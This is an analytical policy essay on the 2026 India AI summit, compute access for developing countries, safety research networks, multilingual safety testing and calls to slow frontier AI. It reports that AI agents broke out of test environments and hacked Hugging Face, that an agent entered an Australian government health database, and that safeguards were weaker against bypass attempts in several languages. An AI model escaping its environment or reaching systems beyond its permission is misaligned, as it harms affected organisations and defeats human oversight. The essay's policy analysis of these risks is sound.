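Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the Charter. *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), in the Indian weekly Organiser, gives the number as 22 countries. Both could be right if the other three were organisations. On either count, only about a quarter of those who took note of the Charter in the Declaration endorsed it. The notes to Garg's interview with Carnegie India overstate the Charter's status by calling it a "collective commitment" that the Declaration adopted. Since February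 the Charter has had little visible effect beyond those endorsements.

The Global AI Impact Commons is an online collection of AI projects that have already helped people such as farmers, pupils or patients. Each entry follows the same format and lists the project's results, its partners, and the money, staff and technology it needed, so that a ministry in another country can judge whether it could run a similar project.

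One entry is Adalat AI, a tool for Indian courtrooms. According to Singh and colleagues, it needs few resources and suits courts in the common-law tradition, and some of the African countries that share this tradition with India are now trying it. A Ghanaian official could learn something useful from this example without any new GPUs.

Carnegie India helped build the Commons, so its researchers have an interest in its success, but they are frank about what could go wrong. Somebody has to check new entries and update old ones, and in April 2026 the Commons still needed a permanent institution and stable funding. The researchers also want it to include failed projects. A minister can't learn how often a type of project works from a collection of successes, since the entry on Adalat AI would look the same even if nine other courtroom tools had been abandoned.

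### Maitri and the missing GPU-hours

Maitri is the proposal closest to what Bangladesh requested in Geneva. The name means "friendship" in Hindi and also stands for Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure. Garg presented it at the summit as a platform for countries to share compute, data and models. In the session that Digital Watch transcribed, he called it non-binding, voluntary and modular, so a country could choose which parts to adopt. He hoped it would make computing cheaper by using machines more fully and reducing the cost of arranging access.

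Garg has compared this approach with India's public digital systems, such as UPI, which lets customers of different banks pay each other by phone. UPI works because customers already have money in their accounts. A platform for sharing compute similarly needs somebody with spare machines, and Maitri would not supply any itself.

India is an obvious candidate to supply Africa with compute. In the same session, Shikoh Gitau, who estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, said she could come to India with that number and ask, "how many of them can you give me?" That amount is less than 1% of what India's public pool could provide in a year, and it would cost about ₹290 million ($3.3 million) at the average Indian bid price. Thousands of the pool's GPUs had no user at the time.

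India does not appear to have made such an offer, or to have launched Maitri. The Declaration does not mention the platform, and neither does the South Centre's long list of the summit's outcomes. The message of Garg's interview in May was that the real work "begins now". In October, India joined nine other pilot countries in a programme with the UN agency ITU, bringing "its model of shared compute", according to IANS's *India partners as pilot country with ITU to bridge AI gap* (2026). Other governments can learn from the model, but that does not give a researcher in Burundi access to GPUs.

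Private supply may arrive sooner. Gitau said that Cassava, an African technology company, was installing 2,000 GPUs. If they ran all year, they would provide 17.5 million GPU-hours, seven times her estimate of the continent's needs. Cassava would presumably charge a commercial price that many universities can't pay.

### What the United States offered

Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, led the American delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He welcomed the move from safety to impact but doubted that the summits' new names were "much more than cosmetic", because too many international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue, still had an atmosphere of fear.

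He also argued that a focus on safety and speculative risks protects established companies and "isolates developing countries from full participation in the AI economy". The argument has some merit. Large companies can absorb the cost of complying with rules more easily than a start-up in Nairobi can, and the Biden administration had partly justified its chip caps by citing the danger of misuse. But later in the speech Kratsios named financing and a shortage of technical skill as the two additional barriers that developing countries face. Neither results from safety policy, and ending safety testing would not make GPUs affordable in a country such as Malawi.

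His announcements at least addressed those two barriers. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists a new Treasury-backed fund at the World Bank and new financing programmes at several American agencies, including the Export-Import Bank. A Tech Prosperity Corps within the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help put AI into public services. The Commerce Department would include leading foreign AI companies in American export packages, which could suit India's Sarvam but would not help countries without such a company. The American standards agency would also work on secure standards for AI agents.

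Neither the speech nor the announcement gave a sum for the financing. Much of it was meant to help countries import American technology, so a government that preferred Chinese chips or a European cloud company would gain little. A cheap loan could still be worth a great deal to a country that wanted to buy American technology anyway, because financing costs add so much to the price of a GPU-hour.

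Kratsios said that American companies could build infrastructure for other countries, adding, "it's yours". Those countries may own the buildings and the chips, but they do not own closed American models, as the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos showed four months later.

### Britain's two announcements

Britain's Deputy Prime Minister, David Lammy, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, were due to argue at the summit that AI could drive growth, create jobs and improve public services everywhere, according to the UK government's *UK to champion how AI can supercharge growth, unlock new jobs* (2026). Britain's contribution to AI for Development, the programme that began at Bletchley Park, had risen to £58 million.

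Two of the three new projects were a centre to help AI work in 40 African languages and an observatory for responsible AI in South and Southeast Asia. The third was a computing hub at the University of Cape Town, built with Canada, for innovators across Africa. The hub was the clearest offer of compute that Britain or the United States made to developing countries in New Delhi, although the government did not say how many GPUs it would have or what it would cost.

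On the last day, Lammy and Narayan announced funding for AI safety research. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) reports that more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, was now available for research on alignment, which means getting advanced AI systems to do what people intend. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, and the programme offers researchers access to compute as well as money. African researchers who applied for both the Cape Town hub and an alignment grant could have used one to support the other.

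### Why both governments could endorse

Both governments had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier. On 20 February the United States still looked likely to stay out, according to the American news site Common Dreams. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that day that there was "huge consensus" and that he was just trying to maximise the number of endorsers.

A host that wants as many signatories as possible has to remove wording that might deter some of them. Brookings suggests that the United States was able to join because the text refers to voluntary and non-binding frameworks, and that Washington may accept such cooperation even though it opposes binding rules or new international bodies. The absence of the word "safety" probably helped too, since the US government had recently removed it from the name of its own institute.

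Britain's decision is harder to explain. Its objections to the Paris statement, on global governance and national security, apply at least as well to the New Delhi text, which contains nothing definite on either subject. Britain may have wanted to avoid refusing a second time, particularly in India, where British companies earn more than £47.5 billion in revenue.

Endorsing also committed governments to very little. They took note of the Charter "while respecting national laws", which include American export rules. Brazil, Indonesia and Singapore had endorsed the sentence on access to AI resources nine months before the new American chip rule covered them, and they had no grounds for complaint under the Declaration.

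### Disagreement about the result

Aishwarya Narayanan and Danish, writing for the South Centre in May 2026, argue that earlier talks marginalised the priorities of many developing countries and that India corrected this by making those priorities central to the summit's agenda. The Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) welcomed the focus on diffusion and openness. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute also praised the summit, saying it was good for the world that people no longer saw AI only as a race between the United States and China (NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*).

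The New Delhi summit differed from the one at Bletchley Park in who took part and what they discussed. Kenya and Egypt helped run the group on AI resources, whereas at Bletchley Park developing countries had mostly reacted to a British agenda. The change began before New Delhi, as the Paris statement had already put access first. The New Delhi summit spent more time on access, drew more visitors and secured the signature of the United States, but its wording on access was no firmer than that of the Paris statement.

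Critics who thought India had pushed safety aside can point to the text, which does not contain the word "safety" or mention the main frontier risks. Brookings is less concerned and sees safety as "persisting as an implementation challenge for testing and standards". Bengio presented the second International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, and researchers launched a network there for safety work in developing countries. Thirteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Sarvam, promised to publish summaries of how people use their systems and to improve testing for neglected languages and cultures.

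Those language tests could help the countries where safeguards work worst, but they don't replace what was lost. A company that checks whether its model gives sound medical advice in Swahili learns little about whether the model could help with a cyberattack, and the governments in New Delhi didn't agree on a joint way to find out. The loss mattered because scores on tests of hacking ability were rising fast.

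It would be unfair to blame the demand for compute for the lack of a sentence on testing frontier models. Britain and the United States had both renamed their safety institutes in 2025, before India chaired the summit, and Kratsios opposed safety as an organising idea more openly than any developing country did. Including such a sentence would have taken nothing from Kenya or Bangladesh, but it might have led the United States to withhold its endorsement.

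The complaint that the summit promised access without paying for it has the most support. Neither the Declaration nor the Charter's stated aims include a budget. Companies announced more than $200 billion of investment, and two Indian groups, Reliance ($110 billion) and Adani ($100 billion), alone pledged that much. They plan to spend it over seven years or more, largely on data centres in India. But when Guterres asked the summit for $3 billion for all developing countries, he got no recorded pledge.

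Vilas Dhar, the head of an American foundation, spoke the day after hearing technology executives describe such investments to the Indian prime minister. He said the announcements followed "the playbook of the PR press release", and that the conversation sometimes fell flat when he asked who would benefit. India can reasonably answer that the companies are investing for profit and owe Burundi nothing. That answer doesn't apply to the governments that had just recognised the importance of affordable access. Among them, Britain offered part of a computing hub and the United States offered finance for its own exports.

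Even India, which hosted the summit, has not taken its voluntary texts very seriously. It endorsed principles on resource-conscious, energy-efficient AI, but Singh and colleagues point out that companies can still build data centres there without a comprehensive environmental impact assessment.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to the Global Network Initiative. Tejas Bharadwaj of Carnegie India suggests that the Swiss use the summit to discuss a global institution, similar to CERN, that would audit AI models. His reason is that testing is expensive and mostly confined to big companies and a few state institutes. The institution would give developing countries and start-ups access to testing tools, and give other governments independent evidence from places their own testers rarely reach. Its founders would have to agree on a budget, which the governments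 in New Delhi avoided doing.

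## AI safety research in developing countries

On 20 February 2026, researchers from India, South Africa and Brazil launched an AI safety network at the summit where India's technology minister was still collecting endorsements for a declaration that did not include the word "safety". Safety is therefore a concern for some researchers in developing countries, although this might not be clear from their governments' positions alone.

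In India, at least, researchers want to do safety research. The government received more than 400 proposals in its second call for safety projects and chose five, according to the Press Information Bureau (2025). Researchers apply for funding on almost any subject, so the number of proposals doesn't measure how much India worries about AI, but it does show that the Mission's small safety budget was not due to a shortage of researchers who could use it.

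Poorer countries may also have more to lose from highly capable AI. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, argues that such systems would do disproportionate harm where institutions are weak, armed conflict recurs or the economy depends on exports from labour-intensive factories. This is a forecast, but it gives a reason for poor countries in particular to be concerned, which the hosts of the Bletchley Park summit mostly did not.

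A sceptic could argue that much of the concern about AI safety comes with foreign funding. Britain and Canada are paying for a new African hub at the University of Cape Town that will study AI safety, security and peace. It is the twelfth laboratory in their AI programme and the first devoted to policy and governance, according to IDRC, Canada's development research agency. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation, co-leads the hub. The center's staff had led work on an African agenda for AI safety before the grant, but the same two donors were already funding its main projects (Global Center on AI Governance, *GCG Annual Report*, 2026). This funding doesn't show that the concern is insincere, but it probably affects which projects go ahead.

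African critics of the safety agenda mostly object to its choice of risks. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (2026), Liz Orembo, who is helping to develop Kenya's AI policy, argues that international efforts increasingly measure one category of risk and overlook others. She is asking for more kinds of safety research rather than arguing that safety can wait.

### The network launched in New Delhi

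The summit programme listed the new group as the Global South AI Safety Research Network, but its founders call it the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The founders are Digital Futures Lab and the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras, both in India; ITS Rio in Brazil; the Global Center on AI Governance; and the International Innovation Corps.

At the launch of the Global South AI Safety Research Network, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab said that many developing countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. She thinks civil society groups can fill part of the gap because they work close to where people use AI and notice harms that laboratory tests miss. The network would collect this evidence and press for its use in international standards (Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026)).

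She announced five projects for the first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of harms related to gender, for use in a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better evaluation methods, starting with effects on jobs
- a study of whether AI tools help doctors and other clinicians

None of these deals with pathogens or loss of control, so the network will not duplicate the British institute's work. The purchasing guidance could have the quickest effect, because a health ministry can refuse to buy a system that fails a test without waiting for a new law.

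Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example of what such tests might catch. In local languages, the phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking can translate literally as "thrown away water", and a model that takes it literally could miss an emergency. A nurse who speaks the language would spot the mistake at once. But Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Chenai Chair said her Masakhane African Language Hub was working on 50.

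The published summary of the launch mentions no budget for the network, but it reports that Microsoft committed to infrastructure investments and data sharing. This support would help the network but could create a conflict of interest when it tests Microsoft's products. Grants for this kind of work tend to be modest. One twelve-month project on AI governance across India, the Middle East, South America and Africa has a grant of C$134,000, just under US$100,000 (IDRC's *AI and digital governance*).

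In May 2026 the network announced a Global South AI Safety Report, co-chaired by Kalika Bali, an Indian language-technology researcher, and Vukosi Marivate, the UN Panel member from South Africa. They plan to study how people in developing countries build, use and maintain AI, and where existing safety frameworks fall short. The first edition is due before the Swiss summit in 2027 (Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* (2026)). Until then, the network's contribution is mainly plans and advocacy, including a submission to the UN that asked for independent evaluation capacity.

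### Safety bodies in India and Kenya

According to IndiaAI, India's safety institute does its technical work through "cells" at partner institutions and allocates tasks among them. New India Samachar (2026), a government magazine, calls this a hub-and-spoke model. The arrangement costs little and lets specialists stay where they work, but a developer such as Anthropic might be less willing to share an unreleased AI model with a dozen university departments than with one secure team.

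*India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute*, an October 2026 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, calls for India to set up an institute, although the country officially has one. The writer evidently doesn't think the present arrangement counts, and warns that if India waits, "others will define what AI safety means for the developing world".

Six days later Sudeep Shrivastava, the chief operating officer of the IndiaAI Mission, called for wider consultation on AI safety rules (Business Standard, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*, 2026). Mayank Vatsa, a professor at IIT Jodhpur, pointed to a lack of Indian benchmarks. The two problems are related, since Shrivastava would have a stronger case for including India in the talks if he could bring test results that nobody else had.

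Kenya has less money than India but has done more in the international network. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) traces each member's role in the network's three published joint tests. In the second, on languages, Kenyan staff reviewed the answers in Kiswahili and wrote the analysis. In the third, on AI agents, they built ten new tasks and tools on fraud, phishing and impersonation. These topics are close to the mobile-money fraud that the UN Panel thought foreign testers might overlook. Among the members not leading the exercise, only one other contributed new tasks.

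Singapore then ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. The Kenyan institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but no documented compute of its own. If a developer changes its model, Kenya may have to ask someone else to repeat the test.

Lack of compute may not be the reason Kenya has no record of running a model in these exercises. Canada has plenty of compute and has no such record either, and the two countries may have agreed to specialise in languages. Public reports may also leave out some of what the smaller participants did. Kenya's experience still shows that a country can contribute to safety testing before it has much hardware. This partly contradicts India's junior foreign minister, Kirti Vardhan Singh, who said in Geneva that the Global South must first close its capacity gaps to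 take a meaningful part in AI governance (IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026)).

### Safety tests in Kiswahili, Telugu and other languages

The joint language exercise also provides some of the best public evidence on whether models behave less safely outside English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

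The full set had 699 prompts per language, though the institutes translated only part of it for some languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A third model scored the answers, and people then checked the scores. An answer counted as acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

On average, the human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Most languages scored slightly below English, but all were within about 10–15% of it. The weakest results came from attempts to get round the safeguards. In Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

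Japanese has a great deal of digital text, so a shortage of training data can't explain the whole pattern. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages. In Kiswahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 percentage points. A Kenyan ministry choosing between them would learn more from a short test in Kiswahili than from either model's average score.

Some of the unacceptable answers reflected poor language ability more than weak safeguards. One Telugu answer to a question about somebody's parents was incomprehensible, and Kenyan reviewers saw models reply in English or repeat the prompt. When asked what to do about a hacked tax account, a model explained how to view the account's transactions. These failures could still hurt someone who needed help. Other answers did fail on safety, for instance by giving part of the harmful information before refusing.

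The automated judge had language problems too. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. In Kiswahili, it did not classify a reply beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal. In the later exercise on agents, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41% depending on which model did the scoring. Adan and colleagues report that it was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili in most risk categories. No Indian institute took part, although Telugu and Hindi are major Indian languages.

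A smaller study found a gap in the same direction. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from a standard collection and excluded 25 about copyright, which the model could not attempt equally well in every language. On the other 75, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages. The overall rate across those five languages was 9.3% (35 of 375), and the highest was 10.7%, in Swahili and Bengali.

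The samples are small. Zero unsafe answers out of 75 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%, so Tagalog's five could partly be due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why all five languages differ from English in the same way, though the requests in each language were translations of the same set. The study also relied on machine translation and a small automated judge, and the joint exercises suggest that such judges make more mistakes in these languages.

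Together, the two studies are good evidence that safeguards often weaken outside English, but they don't show by how much in the latest closed models. Developers could help measure this by publishing failure rates for each language, as the Global South Alliance's *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* recommends.

### The claim that safety helps innovation

Two of the researchers who studied Kenya's role had earlier co-written *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, published by Brookings, which argues that safety work pays for itself and that a country does not have to choose between safety and growth. Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) expect safety work to prevent expensive failures, fit technology to local conditions, build the trust that attracts users and investors, and strengthen poorer countries in negotiations.

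Their best evidence concerns the cost of failure. In 2022, criminals attacked more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. The attacks cost the country about 2.4% of a year's GDP, according to the figure they cite. But they don't attribute the attacks to AI, and good backups would probably have reduced the damage more than any test of a language model. The case for testing depends on what AI may add to such attacks, and it has become easier to make since 2025 as models have become better at hacking.

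Their claim that cybercrime cost African countries 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, in 2021 also can't be right. Africa's combined GDP was well over $2 trillion, so $4.12 billion would be less than 0.2% of it.

The Bataan nuclear power plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never produced electricity, has been cited to show the value of attention to local risks. It is a good example of why a government should settle safety questions before it builds. The lesson applies more to a data centre on a flood plain than to a chatbot, which a ministry can withdraw at little cost if it performs badly.

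Their example for trust is M-PESA, the Kenyan service for sending money by phone. They credit its strong security and institutional backing with reassuring users. That is plausible, but they don't compare it with a less secure service, and M-PESA was also far more convenient than carrying cash across the country. They add that public trust in AI is already high in much of the Global Majority. If so, people may adopt AI whether or not it is safe. Safety work would then do little to speed up adoption, though it would still be worth doing to protect people whose trust is misplaced.

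Many people may not know enough about AI for test results to affect their trust. The Global Center on AI Governance reports that, in a survey based on 3,095 interviews, about two thirds of South Africans had a very limited understanding of what "AI" means. Officials and investors are more likely to read an evaluation, so the results probably affect their trust more.

Wiaterek and colleagues also say that clear and stable rules attract investment, but they don't measure the effect. Lokshin's trade model gives this some support, because in it distrust eliminates nearly all the computing that developing countries could otherwise export to OECD countries. But the buyers in his model distrust governments, so a Kenyan report on chatbot safety might not reassure them.

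The evidence shows that security failures can be very expensive, and the joint exercise showed that local testing finds problems English tests miss. The claimed effects on adoption, investment and bargaining power still lack evidence, as did Aneja's similar claim in Geneva that weak oversight slows adoption. Governments could test the claim about adoption fairly cheaply. A health ministry might give some clinics an AI tool that local evaluators had checked and corrected, give others the original, and compare how many nurses in each group were still using it a year later.

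### How much compute an evaluation needs

Vij and colleagues don't report how much compute the language exercise used, but it can be roughly estimated. Ten languages, 699 prompts and two models give 13,980 answers. If each prompt and its answer total 1,000 tokens, the exercise used about 14 million tokens. A model performs roughly two calculations per parameter for each token. At 30 billion parameters, the top of the range that Vij and colleagues give for the two models, the exercise would take about 8.4 × 10¹⁷ calculations. Doubling this to allow for the automated judge gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁸.

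An H100 can theoretically do nearly a thousand trillion calculations a second. If it runs at only a tenth of that speed while answering prompts, the exercise takes 4.7 GPU-hours and costs about $14 at $3 an hour. Some versions of Mistral Large have about four times as many parameters, but the exercise would still cost well under $100 with a model of that size.

Training needs about six calculations per parameter for each token, because the computer also has to work out how to change the weights. It also involves far more tokens. A model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need 1.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a million times as many as the test.

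Tests of AI agents need more compute than question-and-answer tests, because an agent may work on one task for hours. The third row of the table assumes a test with as many tasks as CyberGym (1,507), a million tokens for each attempt, and a large model that uses 100 billion of its parameters at a time.

| Job | Calculations | H100-hours | Cost at $3 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language exercise, one run | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 4.7 | $14 |
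| Language exercise, ten runs | 1.7 × 10¹⁹ | 47 | $140 |
| Large agent test, ten runs | 3.0 × 10²¹ | 8,400 | $25,000 |
| Training a 30-billion-parameter model | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,250,000 | $3.75 million |

The training row assumes that the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, since training uses them more efficiently. All of these figures could be several times too high or too low, but even a tenfold error would leave the figure for the language test far below the one for training.

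The total can also be misleading, because a large model needs many GPUs at once just to hold its weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs at least 13 H100s. An evaluator with a single GPU couldn't run it at a useful speed and would need to rent a larger machine for a few days. This is a reason for countries to share such a machine.

Labor would cost far more than compute in the language exercise. If a Kenyan specialist spent ten minutes translating or checking each of the 699 prompts and five minutes reviewing each of the 1,398 answers, the work would take about 233 hours, or nearly six weeks full-time. At $20 an hour, that would cost $4,660, compared with about $1.40 for that language's share of the compute. A second reviewer would add more than $2,000, but Vij and colleagues' concerns about limited cross-checking suggest that this is worthwhile.

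Safety research that changes models can also take little compute if the models are small. Sunbird AI in Uganda used about 20 GPU-hours to study how much recorded speech a system needs to learn to transcribe Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu, according to Adan and colleagues. The South African company Lelapa AI trained InkubaLM, a language model with 0.4 billion parameters, on 2.4 billion tokens. One pass through that text would take about 13 GPU-hours on A100s, the older chips Lelapa used. Researchers studying how safeguards work in the largest models need much more compute, because results from small models may not apply to them.

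### Where compute and safety compete

At these prices, testing would take hardly any money from a national computing programme. A small research group, however, has to choose between researchers and compute. A grant the size of IDRC's C$134,000 would pay for one or two researchers for a year or about 32,000 GPU-hours, but not both. The group would probably do better to hire the researchers and spend a few hundred dollars on compute.

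Competition for specialists is more serious. Somebody who can run an open-weight model, write good tests in Kiswahili and explain the results to a minister could also work on a national model or earn more at a start-up. Only four contributors to the language exercise were Kenyan. If a new data centre hired two of them, Kenya would gain compute but be much less able to test the systems running on it. Training more people would help both priorities, but it takes years.

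Negotiators also have too little time. A small ministry may send one official to Geneva, who must choose between discussing GPUs and incident reports in a few minutes of speaking time. Safety groups add to the workload by creating new forums. At the New Delhi launch, Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras noted that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate. Even the network's leaders are short of time. Digital Futures Lab's May 2026 newsletter lists Aneja as giving a speech in Berlin and attending meetings in Singapore and Hawaii.

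Pairing the two requests would save some of this time, and several groups already do so. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN Call for Written Input* asked for a global compute fund and also made safe AI in Africa a priority. An Oxford workshop proposed that India offer partner countries compute credits on its public supercomputers, and that Global Majority experts lead a review of AI's harms and benefits after release (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries*, 2025).

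### Where one depends on the other

Safety research depends most on compute when it has to continue over time. Adan and colleagues examined 12 African evaluation projects and rated only two as highly independent, Sunbird's and one at South African universities. Both teams controlled the design of their tests and the resources to run them. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of independence partly assumes this link between independence and control of resources, but relying on short-term support is still a practical problem. The team behind IrokoBench, a benchmark in 17 African languages, had to combine support from five short-term sources. When compute credits expire, the team can't easily test the next version of a model.

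More compute doesn't always give local researchers control. In one of the 12 projects, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans from 120 pregnant patients, and researchers in Spain designed the study and did all the analysis. They trained their model on a single consumer-grade graphics card. The African hospitals could presumably have found such a card, but they would also have needed people with the time, training and authority to lead the work.

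Compute programmes also need evaluators. A government that buys GPUs has to decide which models to run on them, and using them to run an unsafe medical model is worse than not having them. Evaluators can also identify when a small model works as well as a large one, which reduces the number of chips the government needs.

The University of Cape Town could soon show how to combine compute access and safety research. It is due to host both the African safety hub and what Digital Watch describes as the continent's first dedicated public-sector AI computing cluster. Both have British funding. If the cluster's managers reserved 500 GPU-hours a month (worth about $1,500) for the hub, its researchers could repeat the ten-language exercise a hundred times.

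## Calls to slow frontier AI in September 2026 and the fear of exclusion

A worldwide limit on AI development might stop a country without compute from ever catching up. That would be a much greater loss than the small expense to a university of reserving a few hundred GPU-hours for safety researchers. Governments had to take this risk seriously in September 2026, when the head of a leading AI company called for a slowdown and several of his competitors agreed.

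### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Companies would continue training but take longer to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Amodei published the essay on a Saturday and other company heads had joined his call by Monday.

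Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026 because it increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is only a forecast, but if he is right, a bank in Nairobi would be as exposed as one in New York.

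Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. Today's models are strong enough for that, and he thinks an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk.

Under his plan, each frontier company would first give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic committed to doing this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

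Stokel-Walker reports in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea of a slowdown but did not help work out the details. The heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to continue at full speed (*UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, The Brussels Times, 2026). Nvidia sells AI chips, so a slowdown could cost it a great deal.

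Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic set the pace, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. Countries far behind in AI have more reason to object. Amodei writes that companies could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A slowdown that preserves the American lead may be the only kind Washington would accept, but a minister in Islamabad would fear it. None of the three steps gives a specific role to countries without frontier companies.

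### The Finnish and Norwegian call

On 21 September, Finland and Norway published a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which remained open for other leaders to sign. The two countries call on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before they deploy a model and enough access for independent evaluators. They call on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, support verification and bring states together when a model passes a certain level of capability.

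The leaders do not ask anyone to slow down, although mandatory testing would delay some releases. They want stronger oversight that does not widen the gap in who benefits from AI. They also want countries in all regions to have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They do not mention compute or money, but "scientific capacity" could include the computers that Kenya's safety institute appears to lack.

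Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at launch, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. Five of the original signatories belong to the Group of 77. Three of them, Bahrain, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, are rich, and the other two are Kenya and South Africa. Kazakhstan, Moldova and Türkiye also joined, but none of the least developed countries did. The United States, China, India, Brazil, Britain and France were not on the list either.

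President William Ruto of Kenya and President Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa asked for stricter testing even though their countries have little frontier compute. They gave up almost nothing by doing so. No Kenyan company was about to release a frontier model, and Kenya could gain from better incident reports.

### How a limit can fix present shares

Anyone who wants to enforce a slower pace will probably consider limiting compute, because officials can count chips more easily than they can measure how quickly researchers produce ideas. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of chips, and the data centre draws a lot of electricity. Very few companies design and make these chips, so a government can also restrict supply, as the United States does with its export rules.

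The effect on poorer countries depends on what the limit applies to. The harshest limit would freeze each country's total compute. The United States has 75% of world capacity and China has 15%, and the Paris Peace Forum's *A blueprint for multinational advanced AI development* puts the European Union's share at 5%. A freeze would therefore leave about 5% for all other countries, including Japan, Britain, India and all of Africa.

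A limit on growth would preserve the same shares, although it sounds fairer. Suppose one country has a million GPUs, another has 1,000, and both grow by the maximum 20% a year. After five years the first has about 2.49 million and the second about 2,490. The first still has a thousand times as many, and the gap has grown from 999,000 GPUs to nearly 2.5 million.

A limit on the largest training runs would restrict OpenAI and Anthropic but leave a university in Accra free to multiply its GPUs by ten. If the leading companies then bought fewer chips, prices might fall, which would help countries that currently can't afford a cluster. A slowdown could therefore narrow the gap if it applied only to the leaders. However, those companies would probably use some of the chips freed from training to run existing models, so prices might not fall much.

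Slower progress can harm poor countries too. If the next generation of models would have helped find a malaria treatment, a year's delay could lead to more deaths there. Amodei knows this argument well because his father died of a disease that doctors could cure a few years later. He answers that progress will still seem fast, which is easier to accept in a country where patients get new treatments quickly.

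### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France held the presidency of the UN Security Council that month and convened ministers to discuss frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable systems, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Altman and Amodei attended the meeting and urged governments to cooperate. The same day, Australia's prime minister revealed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

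Michael Kratsios, who in New Delhi had rejected global governance of AI, said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Donald Trump called concern about AI risks a "hoax" (Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026)). The White House had still brought technology executives together that month to sign an agreement, though it relied mainly on self-regulation.

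China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned the Council against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). He wanted more open-source cooperation, but also for technology companies to accept public regulation. This position suits China, whose companies publish strong open-weight models and are short of the best chips.

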